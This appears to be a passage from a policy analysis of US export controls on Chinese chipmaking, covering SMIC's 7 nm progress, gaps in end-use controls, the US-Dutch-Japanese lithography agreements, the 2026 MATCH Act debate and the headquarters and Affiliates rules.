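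Chris McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that the earlier cases led to the 2022 rule. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) said the Biden administration had seen the impact of the first Trump administration's actions on Jinhua, EUV machines and SMIC, and had concluded that it should expand such controls. CSIS describes the rule as an attempt to fill gaps in those actions. Officials therefore seem to have learned both that equipment controls could hurt Chinese chipmakers and that the existing ones were too loose. These accounts are better evidence that the earlier cases shaped the rule than its resemblance to the Jinhua listing, although McGuire did not trace any particular provision to a particular case.

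### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. Huawei designed the phone's main processor, and SMIC made it with its second 7 nm process, N+2. The October 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese factories back to a level less advanced than 14 nm. Ten months later, SMIC was making a 7 nm chip far more complex than its first ones, for a phone that Huawei expected to sell in the millions.

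SMIC's sales to Huawei appear to have broken American law. The August 2020 rule applies even to chips that never leave China, and CSIS considered it clear that SMIC had used American technology to make the chips it sold to Huawei. But SMIC, as a Chinese foundry with a Chinese customer, has much less to fear from an American penalty than TSMC does.

The phone was weaker evidence that SMIC could make such chips cheaply. Industry sources put SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 50 per cent, whereas TSMC had reached 76 per cent at the same node in 2017. Low yields matter even more for AI processors because they are much larger than phone chips. If defects fall at random and half of the phone chips work, only about 6 per cent of chips four times as large will work, because all four quarters must be free of defects (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Designers can raise this figure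 by including spare circuits, but a foundry with poor yields still gets far fewer working AI chips from each wafer.

### How the end-use control leaked

SMIC could run for a while on stockpiled machines and spare parts. It could also keep buying, because a control on what equipment is used for depends on what the seller knows, and the seller learns much of that from the buyer. Suppliers to SMIC's less advanced factories were expected to get a signed statement of what the equipment was for and check it against other information. Once a machine was installed, they had little power over how SMIC used it.

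The consultancy SemiAnalysis alleged in 2023 that SMIC was buying tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. CSIS's industry sources disagreed. One said that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant". Others said that the rumours about complete machines were entirely false and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Nobody had published proof either way. Several sources also told CSIS that SMIC bought American equipment through shell companies, which would defeat both an end-use control and an Entity List entry.

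Physical connections between factories sometimes made the distinction between advanced and older production meaningless. CSIS describes an advanced SMIC factory and an older one joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. A supplier could truthfully say it had sent a machine to the older factory, but wafers for advanced chips could still reach that machine.

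The gap for foreign-made tools also remained. An American company's overseas plant could legally sell equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, even one on the Entity List, as long as the equipment was outside the EAR and no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Engineers from other countries could service it. SMIC continued to receive technical advice from foreigners after October 2022, and two sources named South Korean companies in particular as suppliers of spare parts and maintenance for American machines.

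Estevez had acknowledged part of the problem from the start. He told the CNAS audience that a tool from an older production line could be used again and again, though not at scale. BIS accepted that risk because it wanted to avoid restricting ordinary chipmaking, and Estevez said he had "no problem" with China making chips for car airbags.

### The repair of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Most of the additions were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, including Naura, which had kept supplying Jinhua in 2018. Others were an SMIC research company, factories linked to Huawei, and investment firms that BIS said had helped China acquire foreign chip businesses.

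The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) also dropped the "uniquely required" test for SMIC. BIS now presumes denial for everything subject to the EAR that goes to SMIC's parent company, with case-by-case review only for items used to make 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm factory. Wafer size is a much better dividing line than the old test because factories make advanced chips only on 300 mm wafers, so a machine that handles only 200 mm wafers can't be used on a 7 nm line.

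The next table shows how the rules treated equipment that suits both older and newer nodes.

| Sale | December 2020 | October 2022 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-made tool for SMIC's 7 nm factory | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| American-made tool for a 28 nm line at SMIC Beijing | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
| Tool built in Malaysia, outside the EAR, for SMIC's 7 nm factory | No licence needed | No licence needed if no American takes part | Licence needed for many types of tool |

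The last row changed because BIS gave 16 organisations a new mark, "footnote 5", which works like Huawei's footnote 1. The 16 include SMIC, several of its subsidiaries and Fujian Jinhua. A foreign-made tool can now come under American control if it contains a single chip made with American equipment, as almost every modern tool does. According to CSIS, BIS wanted to reproduce the "Huawei effect", in which suppliers around the world stop dealing with a company. The rule exempts tools from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not Malaysia, Singapore or South Korea.

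In theory, the end-use control already covered much of what these listings were meant to stop. But exporters had asked the government to publicly identify the factories that made advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that naming them would improve compliance. A supplier can check a name more easily than it can find out what happens inside a factory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* adds that a list helps allied governments, which have fewer people to investigate how buyers use equipment.

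BIS also strengthened the end-use control. It published eight new "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. One is an order from a supposedly non-advanced factory for equipment designed for advanced chips. Another is a factory's physical connection to an advanced one, such as SMIC's wafer bridge. BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. Friedman, O'Casey and Xing (2024) explain in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that factories had been able to pack in much more memory without crossing the old 18 nm limit.

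Some of the new equipment controls directly targeted multi-patterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer several times. Speed is valuable in this process, and BIS restricted technology that makes certain lithography machines process wafers more than 1 per cent faster.

The fix was incomplete. McGuire testified in November 2025 that American toolmakers' sales to the restricted factories had slowed in the three months after the rule. But several SMIC subsidiaries, including the one in Tianjin, were still under looser terms than the parent company and could keep receiving equipment. Newer SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin weren't on the list. SMIC describes them as 28 nm plants, though McGuire said there was evidence that they were working on much more advanced chips. SMIC's most advanced factory was also still getting tools and maintenance from companies in allied countries.

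McGuire urged BIS to list the missing factories and affiliates on the strictest terms, but argued that lists alone could not keep up with China's rapid factory construction and complex company structures. McGuire therefore also wanted to restrict all equipment for 300 mm wafers throughout China, which would be far easier to enforce. This would also hold back China's production of ordinary chips, which BIS had deliberately left unrestricted in 2022, but McGuire regards that effect as a benefit.

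### SMIC in 2026

SMIC has continued to improve its 7 nm process. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports on an analysis of the latest version, N+3. Without EUV, N+3 fits about as many transistors into a given area as N6, a process TSMC introduced in 2020. Its finest wires are closer together than those of Intel's much newer 18A process, but its transistor density is well below 18A's, and it is slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes.

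Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, write that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity constrains Chinese AI chips more immediately than the ability to design them does. CSIS wrote in December 2024 that SMIC was stuck making 7 nm wafers in the low tens of thousands a month, after once expecting to make hundreds of thousands. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with a 2023 CSIS paper, which reported a planned capacity of 35,000 for SMIC's 7 nm factory. SMIC may therefore have fallen less far behind its plans than CSIS's 2024 comparison suggests.

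SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier, and its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). James argues that American sanctions have given the company a captive market. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. These figures cover all of SMIC's nodes, so they are weak evidence about 7 nm. The AI-related products that SMIC credited for the growth included controllers and specialty memory, not only the processors that train models.

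### Did the controls fail, or come too late?

Chinese state media immediately said the Mate 60 Pro showed "how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". This is largely right, judged by the goals American officials had stated. The 2020 listing was supposed to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm and below, and Estevez had predicted that the 2022 rule would shut down advanced production at Chinese logic factories. SMIC made the phone's processor while both measures were in force. It relied on American technology to do so, which means Washington had leverage over SMIC and failed to use it effectively.

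CSIS instead sees the phone as a sign that the controls came too late and covered too little. The dates support this. SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020, before its listing, and was selling 7 nm chips before the October 2022 rule. It had bought most of the necessary machines legally, and the Japanese and Dutch restrictions took effect only around the time of the launch. A factory well stocked with machines and spare parts would not have shown much damage by then, even if the controls hurt it later.

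But an earlier or stricter control on SMIC might also have failed. The memory maker YMTC offers a partial test, because BIS listed it in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for all items. YMTC was hit hard at first and had to shelve its plans for a more advanced flash chip. Within a year it was reportedly confident enough to restart advanced production, helped by subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American equipment it already owned and better Chinese tools. CSIS itself doubted that an equally strict listing would have closed SMIC's advanced factories. It saw a clear path to closing them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands suddenly and simultaneously imposed restrictions on the whole of China.

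The evidence since 2023 favours a mixed answer. TSMC moved from 7 nm to 5 nm in about two years, while SMIC was still refining 7 nm in 2026, four years after it first sold 7 nm chips, so something has held it back. The lack of EUV machines probably explains much of the delay. CSIS found in 2023 that no major chipmaker outside China had mass-produced 5 nm chips without them. The Dutch government had blocked their export to China before BIS listed SMIC. Because that restriction covered the whole country and only one company makes the machines, it did not depend on anyone knowing what a factory would use them for.

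## Lithography machines and the agreements with the Netherlands and Japan

The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that SMIC lacks come from one Dutch company, ASML, and the Dutch government has refused to license their export to China since 2019. For most other advanced tools, the United States has needed help from both the Netherlands and Japan. It relied on persuasion in 2019 and on a confidential agreement in 2023. In December 2026, Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would set US allies a deadline.

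### Why lithography is easier to control than chips

An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, weighs roughly 180 tonnes and ships in dozens of freight containers. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, to a handful of chipmakers, so it knows where each one is. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase, but nobody could move an EUV machine to China unnoticed and get it running without ASML's help.

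The need for that help continues after delivery. Engineers have to install and calibrate the machine, then replace worn parts and update its software for as long as it runs. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, says chipmakers need a continuing relationship with their toolmakers to keep their production lines competitive. A government can therefore restrict the use of a machine years after its sale by stopping service visits.

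ASML also depends on a few suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only source of its lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, which gives the US government some leverage over machines assembled in the Netherlands.

Control over the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines is weaker. The most capable are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. They have been in commercial use since the mid-2000s, and SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with them by printing a layer in several steps. ASML's only competitor in immersion machines is Nikon of Japan. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for machines that project patterns onto wafers, according to CSIS's *Clues to the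 U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The two governments could have stopped nearly all new sales to China, but Chinese factories already owned many immersion machines and used most of them to make ordinary chips that nobody was trying to ban.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States coordinated such restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for China. CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, which suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet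 trade.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 and has 42 participating countries. They share a list of sensitive goods, but the arrangement isn't aimed at any particular country, and each government decides whether to approve a sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, reports that Russia, which is a participant, has obstructed updates to the list. Washington could hardly expect such a group to adopt new restrictions aimed at Beijing, so it has negotiated with a few supplier countries at a time.

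The Wassenaar Arrangement still mattered for EUV lithography because its control list included the technology. The Netherlands therefore already required an export licence for each machine before any dispute over China began.

### How The Hague came to withhold EUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had worked to reverse that decision. Officials first checked whether they could block the sale under American law. The de minimis rule would have allowed this if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value, but the share was lower.

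American officials turned to diplomacy instead and held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, lobbied the Dutch government. When Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had run out by then, and soon after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. CSIS dates the end of Dutch EUV licences for China to 2019, and the machine was still in the Netherlands in 2020.

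This required no new law in either country. The Dutch government could already refuse a licence, and it did not have to announce a change of policy. CSIS pointed out that a Dutch move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial might never be published. This discretion was useful to a government that feared Chinese retaliation. It also meant that the restriction depended on the Dutch government's continued agreement, because American law would not have stopped ASML from selling the machines if that government had changed its position.

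The refusal worked well as a control, but it covered only EUV machines. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+, recounts that Chinese chipmakers switched to DUV machines.

In testimony, McGuire links the EUV case to the Biden administration's equipment controls. There is also earlier evidence of a link. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed extending the approach by having the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move together towards refusing licences for EUV and immersion machines. CSIS connects that recommendation to both the October 2022 rule and the negotiations that followed.

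### Why Washington acted first in October 2022

The Biden administration consulted its allies before October 2022 but then imposed its equipment controls alone. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could because they expected restrictions, so longer negotiations would have let them buy more. American officials also wanted to show that the United States was willing to bear the costs it was asking allies to bear.

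There was a serious risk that the plan would cost American companies revenue and strengthen their competitors, with almost no effect on China. BIS had listed 11 types of advanced equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. Dutch and Japanese companies had related skills but had stayed out of these markets because developing a competing product could cost billions of dollars and win only a small share. If American companies left China, a Dutch or Japanese company could have the whole Chinese market to itself, which might make the investment profitable. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

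The United States therefore asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from "backfilling", that is, selling replacements for the tools that American companies could no longer sell to China. It also asked them to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines, which no American company makes.

### What the three governments agreed in January 2023

The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 but published nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had to work out some details. The governments probably kept the agreement secret to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that the agreement covered both advanced lithography and backfilling.

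CSIS inferred that the three governments had probably agreed to restrict all immersion machines as well as EUV. The Dutch rule turned out to be narrower. It covered ASML's newer immersion models, beginning with the NXT:2000i, but not older ones such as the NXT:1980i. The older models print less accurately but are good enough for multi-patterning.

The two allies also wrote rules of a different kind from the American one, as the next table shows.

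| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Listed tools | 11 types of advanced equipment | Newer immersion machines and some deposition tools | 23 types, from cleaning to lithography |
| Where a licence is needed | China | Everywhere outside the European Union | Everywhere, with easier terms for 42 countries |
| Unlisted tools for an advanced Chinese factory | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No general requirement | No general requirement |
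| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support an advanced factory, even if the machine is foreign | No equivalent rule for Dutch citizens | No equivalent rule for Japanese citizens |

Neither ally named China in its rule, which made the measures easier to defend in Beijing. The differences in the last two rows mattered more in practice. The American controls depended heavily on end users and end uses, whereas the allied controls were mostly lists of machines. If an advanced SMIC factory needed an ordinary, unlisted etching machine, an American supplier had to apply for a licence and expect a refusal. A Japanese supplier could sell a similar machine freely, provided the machine was not subject to the EAR, and send its own engineers to maintain it.

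Part of the reason is legal. The 2022 rule drew on powers that Congress had given the Commerce Department, including the power to control what Americans do abroad. CSIS noted that many other governments' export control laws allow some restrictions only to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore could not simply copy the US rule, even if they agreed with its aims.

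BIS dealt with one of the gaps itself in October 2023, when it set a zero de minimis limit that brought immersion models such as the NXT:1980i under American control if they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to the same models in September 2024, so ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands had thus adopted a control that the United States first imposed unilaterally, though only for a few models from one company.

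### The surge in tool purchases

Seven months passed between the January 2023 agreement and the Dutch rule, and ASML could keep shipping many of the newly restricted machines under existing licences until the end of 2023. Chinese factories used the time to stock up on machines, and they kept buying afterwards because most tools remained legal to sell to them.

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on these companies' products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China provided 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue.

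Most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, as did most of the dry DUV machines it sold in 2023 and 2024. According to IO+, Chinese buyers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 of them are thought to be running in Chinese factories. Huawei's suppliers can use these machines to make its Ascend AI chips, although at higher cost and with lower yields than on EUV machines.

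The $38 billion does not measure how much the controls leaked, because it includes maintenance and equipment for the many older-chip factories China was building, which American policy allowed. Some of the 2024 purchases may also have replaced later ones, since a chipmaker that fears a future ban will buy early. The committee's comparison between suppliers is better evidence of the gaps. As the United States tightened its rules, toolmakers elsewhere substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies under American restrictions. The committee concluded that the American controls had put American suppliers at a disadvantage.

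This casts doubt on CSIS's confidence in early 2023 that allied companies would not fill the gaps, but it doesn't show that the allies broke the agreement. The committee did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law, and a Japanese company that sells an unlisted machine to SMIC is not necessarily offering a new substitute for a banned American one. The agreement appears to have kept allied companies from developing replacements for the 11 listed types of tool, which was Washington's main worry, but it did much less to stop them from selling more of what they already made.

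The committee blamed the design of the controls more than the companies. The country-wide rules covered only the most advanced equipment, and the rules against named companies left other Chinese buyers free to order. The committee recommended a country-wide ban on older immersion machines and on all tools for 300 mm wafers. If the allies did not adopt the same controls, it wanted Washington to impose them on the allies through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

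### The tool rule of December 2024 and its exemption

BIS had already written an FDPR for tools by the time of that recommendation, but had exempted the allies from it. The December 2024 rule has two versions. The "footnote 5" version applies to SMIC and other named organisations, and the other applies to specified types of advanced equipment bound for anywhere in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Both can cover a foreign-made machine because of a single chip inside it, however little of the machine's value comes from the United States.

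BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and the other 31 countries because it reasoned that their governments had adopted or would adopt similar controls. South Korea is not exempt, so a specified deposition machine built there needs an American licence to go to a factory in Shanghai. If the same company builds the machine in Japan, the Japanese government decides whether to allow the export, even though the chips inside may be identical.

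The exemption was both a concession to allied governments and a form of pressure on them. They kept control over their own exporters, but they could see that BIS had written a rule that could cover every ASML machine and would only have to remove a country from the exemption to apply it. The disadvantage was that Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still sell unlisted tools to factories that their American competitors could not supply, because the exemption depended on where a machine came from and not on whether that country's rules matched the American ones.

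American officials kept negotiating. In the first months of the second Trump administration, they asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining equipment in Chinese factories, according to Lind and Mastanduno. That November, McGuire testified that SMIC's most advanced factory was still getting tools and maintenance from companies in allied countries, which suggests that the talks had achieved little.

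### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced a bill in April 2026 to end the exemption for any ally that does not adopt matching controls. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out the original plan, in this order:

- Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools that China cannot make in sufficient quantity and quality, and the factories to cut off. The list of tools must include all DUV immersion machines.
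- American diplomats meanwhile ask each supplier country to ban the listed tools for the whole of China, and to refuse licences for any equipment or servicing for the listed factories.
- After 150 days, the two departments tell Congress whether each country has done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking verifiable steps.
- If a country has not acted, the Commerce Department applies American controls to its machines, either directly or by restricting the components inside them.

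The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates and training, whether an engineer does the work in person or over the internet. ASML could no longer send spare parts or fix faults remotely for an NXT:1980i that has been running at SMIC for five years. The country-wide ban does not cover existing factories in China whose owners are based elsewhere, so a South Korean company could continue to maintain its machines there.

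Like the December 2024 rule, the bill can cover any foreign machine that contains a chip presumably made with American technology. It also sets the permitted American content at zero, as BIS did for certain immersion machines in 2023. In June Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists removing existing exemptions for allies as one way the Commerce Department could enforce the deadline.

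Baumgartner's version was milder in several ways.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Review of licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Factories cut off, besides those making advanced chips | All those of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | Those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under American restrictions, and of Chinese toolmakers |
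| Expiry | None | After five years |

Hua Hong is a large Chinese foundry that mostly makes older types of chips. Dropping it and the partner companies limited the effect on ordinary chipmaking. The Senate bill also called a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". The House amendment gave diplomats more time but left that sentence out.

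### Where the bill stands, and who opposes it

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes a version of the MATCH Act and that the House could vote on the bill that week. McGuire told them that negotiators had softened the measure. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that suppliers may currently sell to China. The bill would also give Congress a say over AI chip exports and require companies to track their AI chips.

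Its inclusion was in doubt until the last day. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that morning that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. Gallego did expect enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Prominent members of both parties sponsored the bill, including the Democrat Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. The dispute in Washington has therefore been mostly about the bill's scope and its treatment of allies.

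The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma argues that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. In December he cut short an official visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

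Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. ASML, which had long avoided taking a public position, also came out against the MATCH Act, warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026).

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Estimates of what the company could lose usually start with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion it earns from servicing machines there, but IO+ puts the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch also complain of a double standard, because Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint is fair, since a Dutch minister will struggle to explain why ASML should stop repairing old machines to limit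 China's production of AI chips while Nvidia sells China better ones.

Moolenaar replies that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry and eventually push out foreign suppliers. That may well be true in the long run, but ASML can earn a great deal before then, and it spends part of that income on developing its next machines.

A ban on servicing would give Chinese engineers a stronger reason to take apart and copy the machines, because they could no longer get them repaired. Some critics therefore expect the ban to backfire, although engineers already have more than 300 machines they could copy. The ban would also make the machines they depend on less reliable. Which effect would be larger depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make the parts.

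In July, Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has also adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the bill passes and the Dutch government does not act, ASML may have to choose between breaking American rules and breaking Chinese ones.

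### What CoCom suggests about the coalition's future

Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom. No one has published a direct reply, but the record of the chip controls supports some parts of their argument better than others.

They argue first that export controls expand over time. Biden officials promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. CoCom's founders also meant to be selective, but its lists grew because the Soviet civilian and military economies were hard to separate, because the US government used the controls for wider foreign policy purposes, and because American politicians competed to look tough. In the 1970s, American officials also shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to cheat.

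The chip controls have grown in the same way, from EUV machines to newer immersion machines and, under the MATCH Act, to the repair of old ones. But this growth is not always a loss of discipline, because some of it corrected the 2020 restriction on SMIC, which was so narrow that it blocked almost nothing. The changes to the MATCH Act between April and December also show that lawmakers can be persuaded to narrow a control, at least when an ally and a large industry object.

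The second lesson is that banned technology can still get through, as it did to the Soviet Union through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy made poor use of what it got, and they expect China to do much better. They accept that CoCom may also have contributed. The historian Philip Hanson judged that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, and a Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics.

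Whether a delay of that length counts as success depends on the aim. It would not stop China from becoming a serious military rival, just as it did not stop the Soviet Union, but it could matter a great deal in a field that changes as fast as AI. The argument about leaks also applies less to EUV machines than to almost any other product, because they are large and need servicing. And if China makes better use of each machine than the Soviet Union would have, it loses more from each one the controls block.

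The third lesson is that export controls cause friction among allies. CoCom's members shared a military threat and had little trade to lose, yet they still quarrelled. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and investigators traced the improvement to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. When allies frustrated it, Washington sometimes applied American law to their companies. The Reagan administration did so in 1982 to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the measure within months.

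The best reply is that the present coalition is much smaller. CoCom had to coordinate more than a dozen governments across whole industries, while three governments control most of the advanced chip tools China needs. On that basis, Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington should rally its partners to cooperate more. The 2019 and 2023 agreements show that allies can cooperate when the request is limited and they can carry it out under their own laws.

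Even so, events have supported this lesson the most. China is a far more valuable customer than the Soviet Union was, and the Dutch and Japanese see it as less of a military threat than Washington does. Two successive American administrations still got real restrictions from The Hague without openly overriding Dutch law. The most effective of these, the refusal to license EUV exports, has lasted more than seven years. The MATCH Act would probably close gaps that persuasion has left open, since ASML cannot easily do without American components. But it would also endanger the Dutch government's willing cooperation, which Washington would still need in order to learn what ASML's engineers are doing in Chinese factories.

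## Following Chinese companies through subsidiaries, third countries and rented computing

AI chips are much harder to keep track of than ASML's machines, and they work as well in Malaysia as in China, so a Chinese company can use them without importing any. It can have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or it can rent time on someone else's chips. The October 2022 rule prevented neither. BIS later made sellers consider who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are delivered. Since November 2026, sellers have also had to consider which customers will use the chips over the internet.

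### The headquarters rule

In October 2023 BIS announced that sellers would need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent company is, wherever the buyer took delivery. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and treats Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

Suppose Alibaba wanted H100s for a data centre in Singapore. In early 2023, its Singaporean subsidiary could buy them without a licence, because the subsidiary was not on the Entity List and BIS did not require a licence for Singapore. From November 2023, the seller needed one because Alibaba is headquartered in China. The rule covers a new subsidiary from the day Alibaba registers it.

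BIS said it wanted to close a gap in the 2022 rule that let companies from countries of concern obtain controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. Hull had described a similar problem with Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries that spring, but BIS did not cite it, so the similarity does not show that the Inspur case influenced BIS's decision.

The location of an owner's headquarters is a crude measure of risk. Volvo Cars is a Swedish company, but its controlling owner is Geely of Hangzhou, so on a plain reading of the rule a supplier needs an American licence to sell it H100s in Gothenburg. A business that a Chinese investor sets up in Singapore, with no Chinese parent company, may fall outside the rule even if it buys far more chips than Volvo.

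In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the new AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Exporters later asked whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too, and BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers still need a licence everywhere outside the United States if the chips are for a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise obeying the rules could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

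### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters rule covers every Chinese company but only a narrow class of goods. For an ordinary server processor or a less advanced chipmaking tool, a seller still has to check the Entity List, where a listed company's subsidiaries may not appear. To cover such subsidiaries, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign business at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, directly or through other businesses. The Treasury Department had long used the same threshold for financial sanctions.

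For example, a listed Chinese computer maker might own 30 per cent of a server distributor in Malaysia that is not itself on any list, while a listed Chinese chip designer owns 25 per cent and a local family owns the rest. Neither Chinese company has a majority, but the rule adds their shares together, which makes 55 per cent. An American company would then need a licence to sell the distributor even an ordinary processor. The same would apply to sales to a business in Thailand that the distributor wholly owned.

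If the chip designer then sells 6 per cent of the distributor to the local family, the listed companies together own 49 per cent and the automatic restriction no longer applies, although the same people may still run the business. BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign, and to find out the exact percentage whenever they knew that a listed company was among the owners. If they could not find out, they had to apply for a licence.

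This made exporters responsible for work that BIS had previously done itself. An exporter can search the Entity List for a name in seconds, but to add up shareholdings it may have to trace private companies through several countries, some of which publish little about ownership. Every exporter with unfamiliar customers has to do this work, including those that sell nothing of military value. But BIS could hardly find and name more than 20,000 affiliates by itself.

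Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, described the rule as closing loopholes that had undermined export controls. His description connects the rule to evasion in general, but not to Inspur or any other single company.

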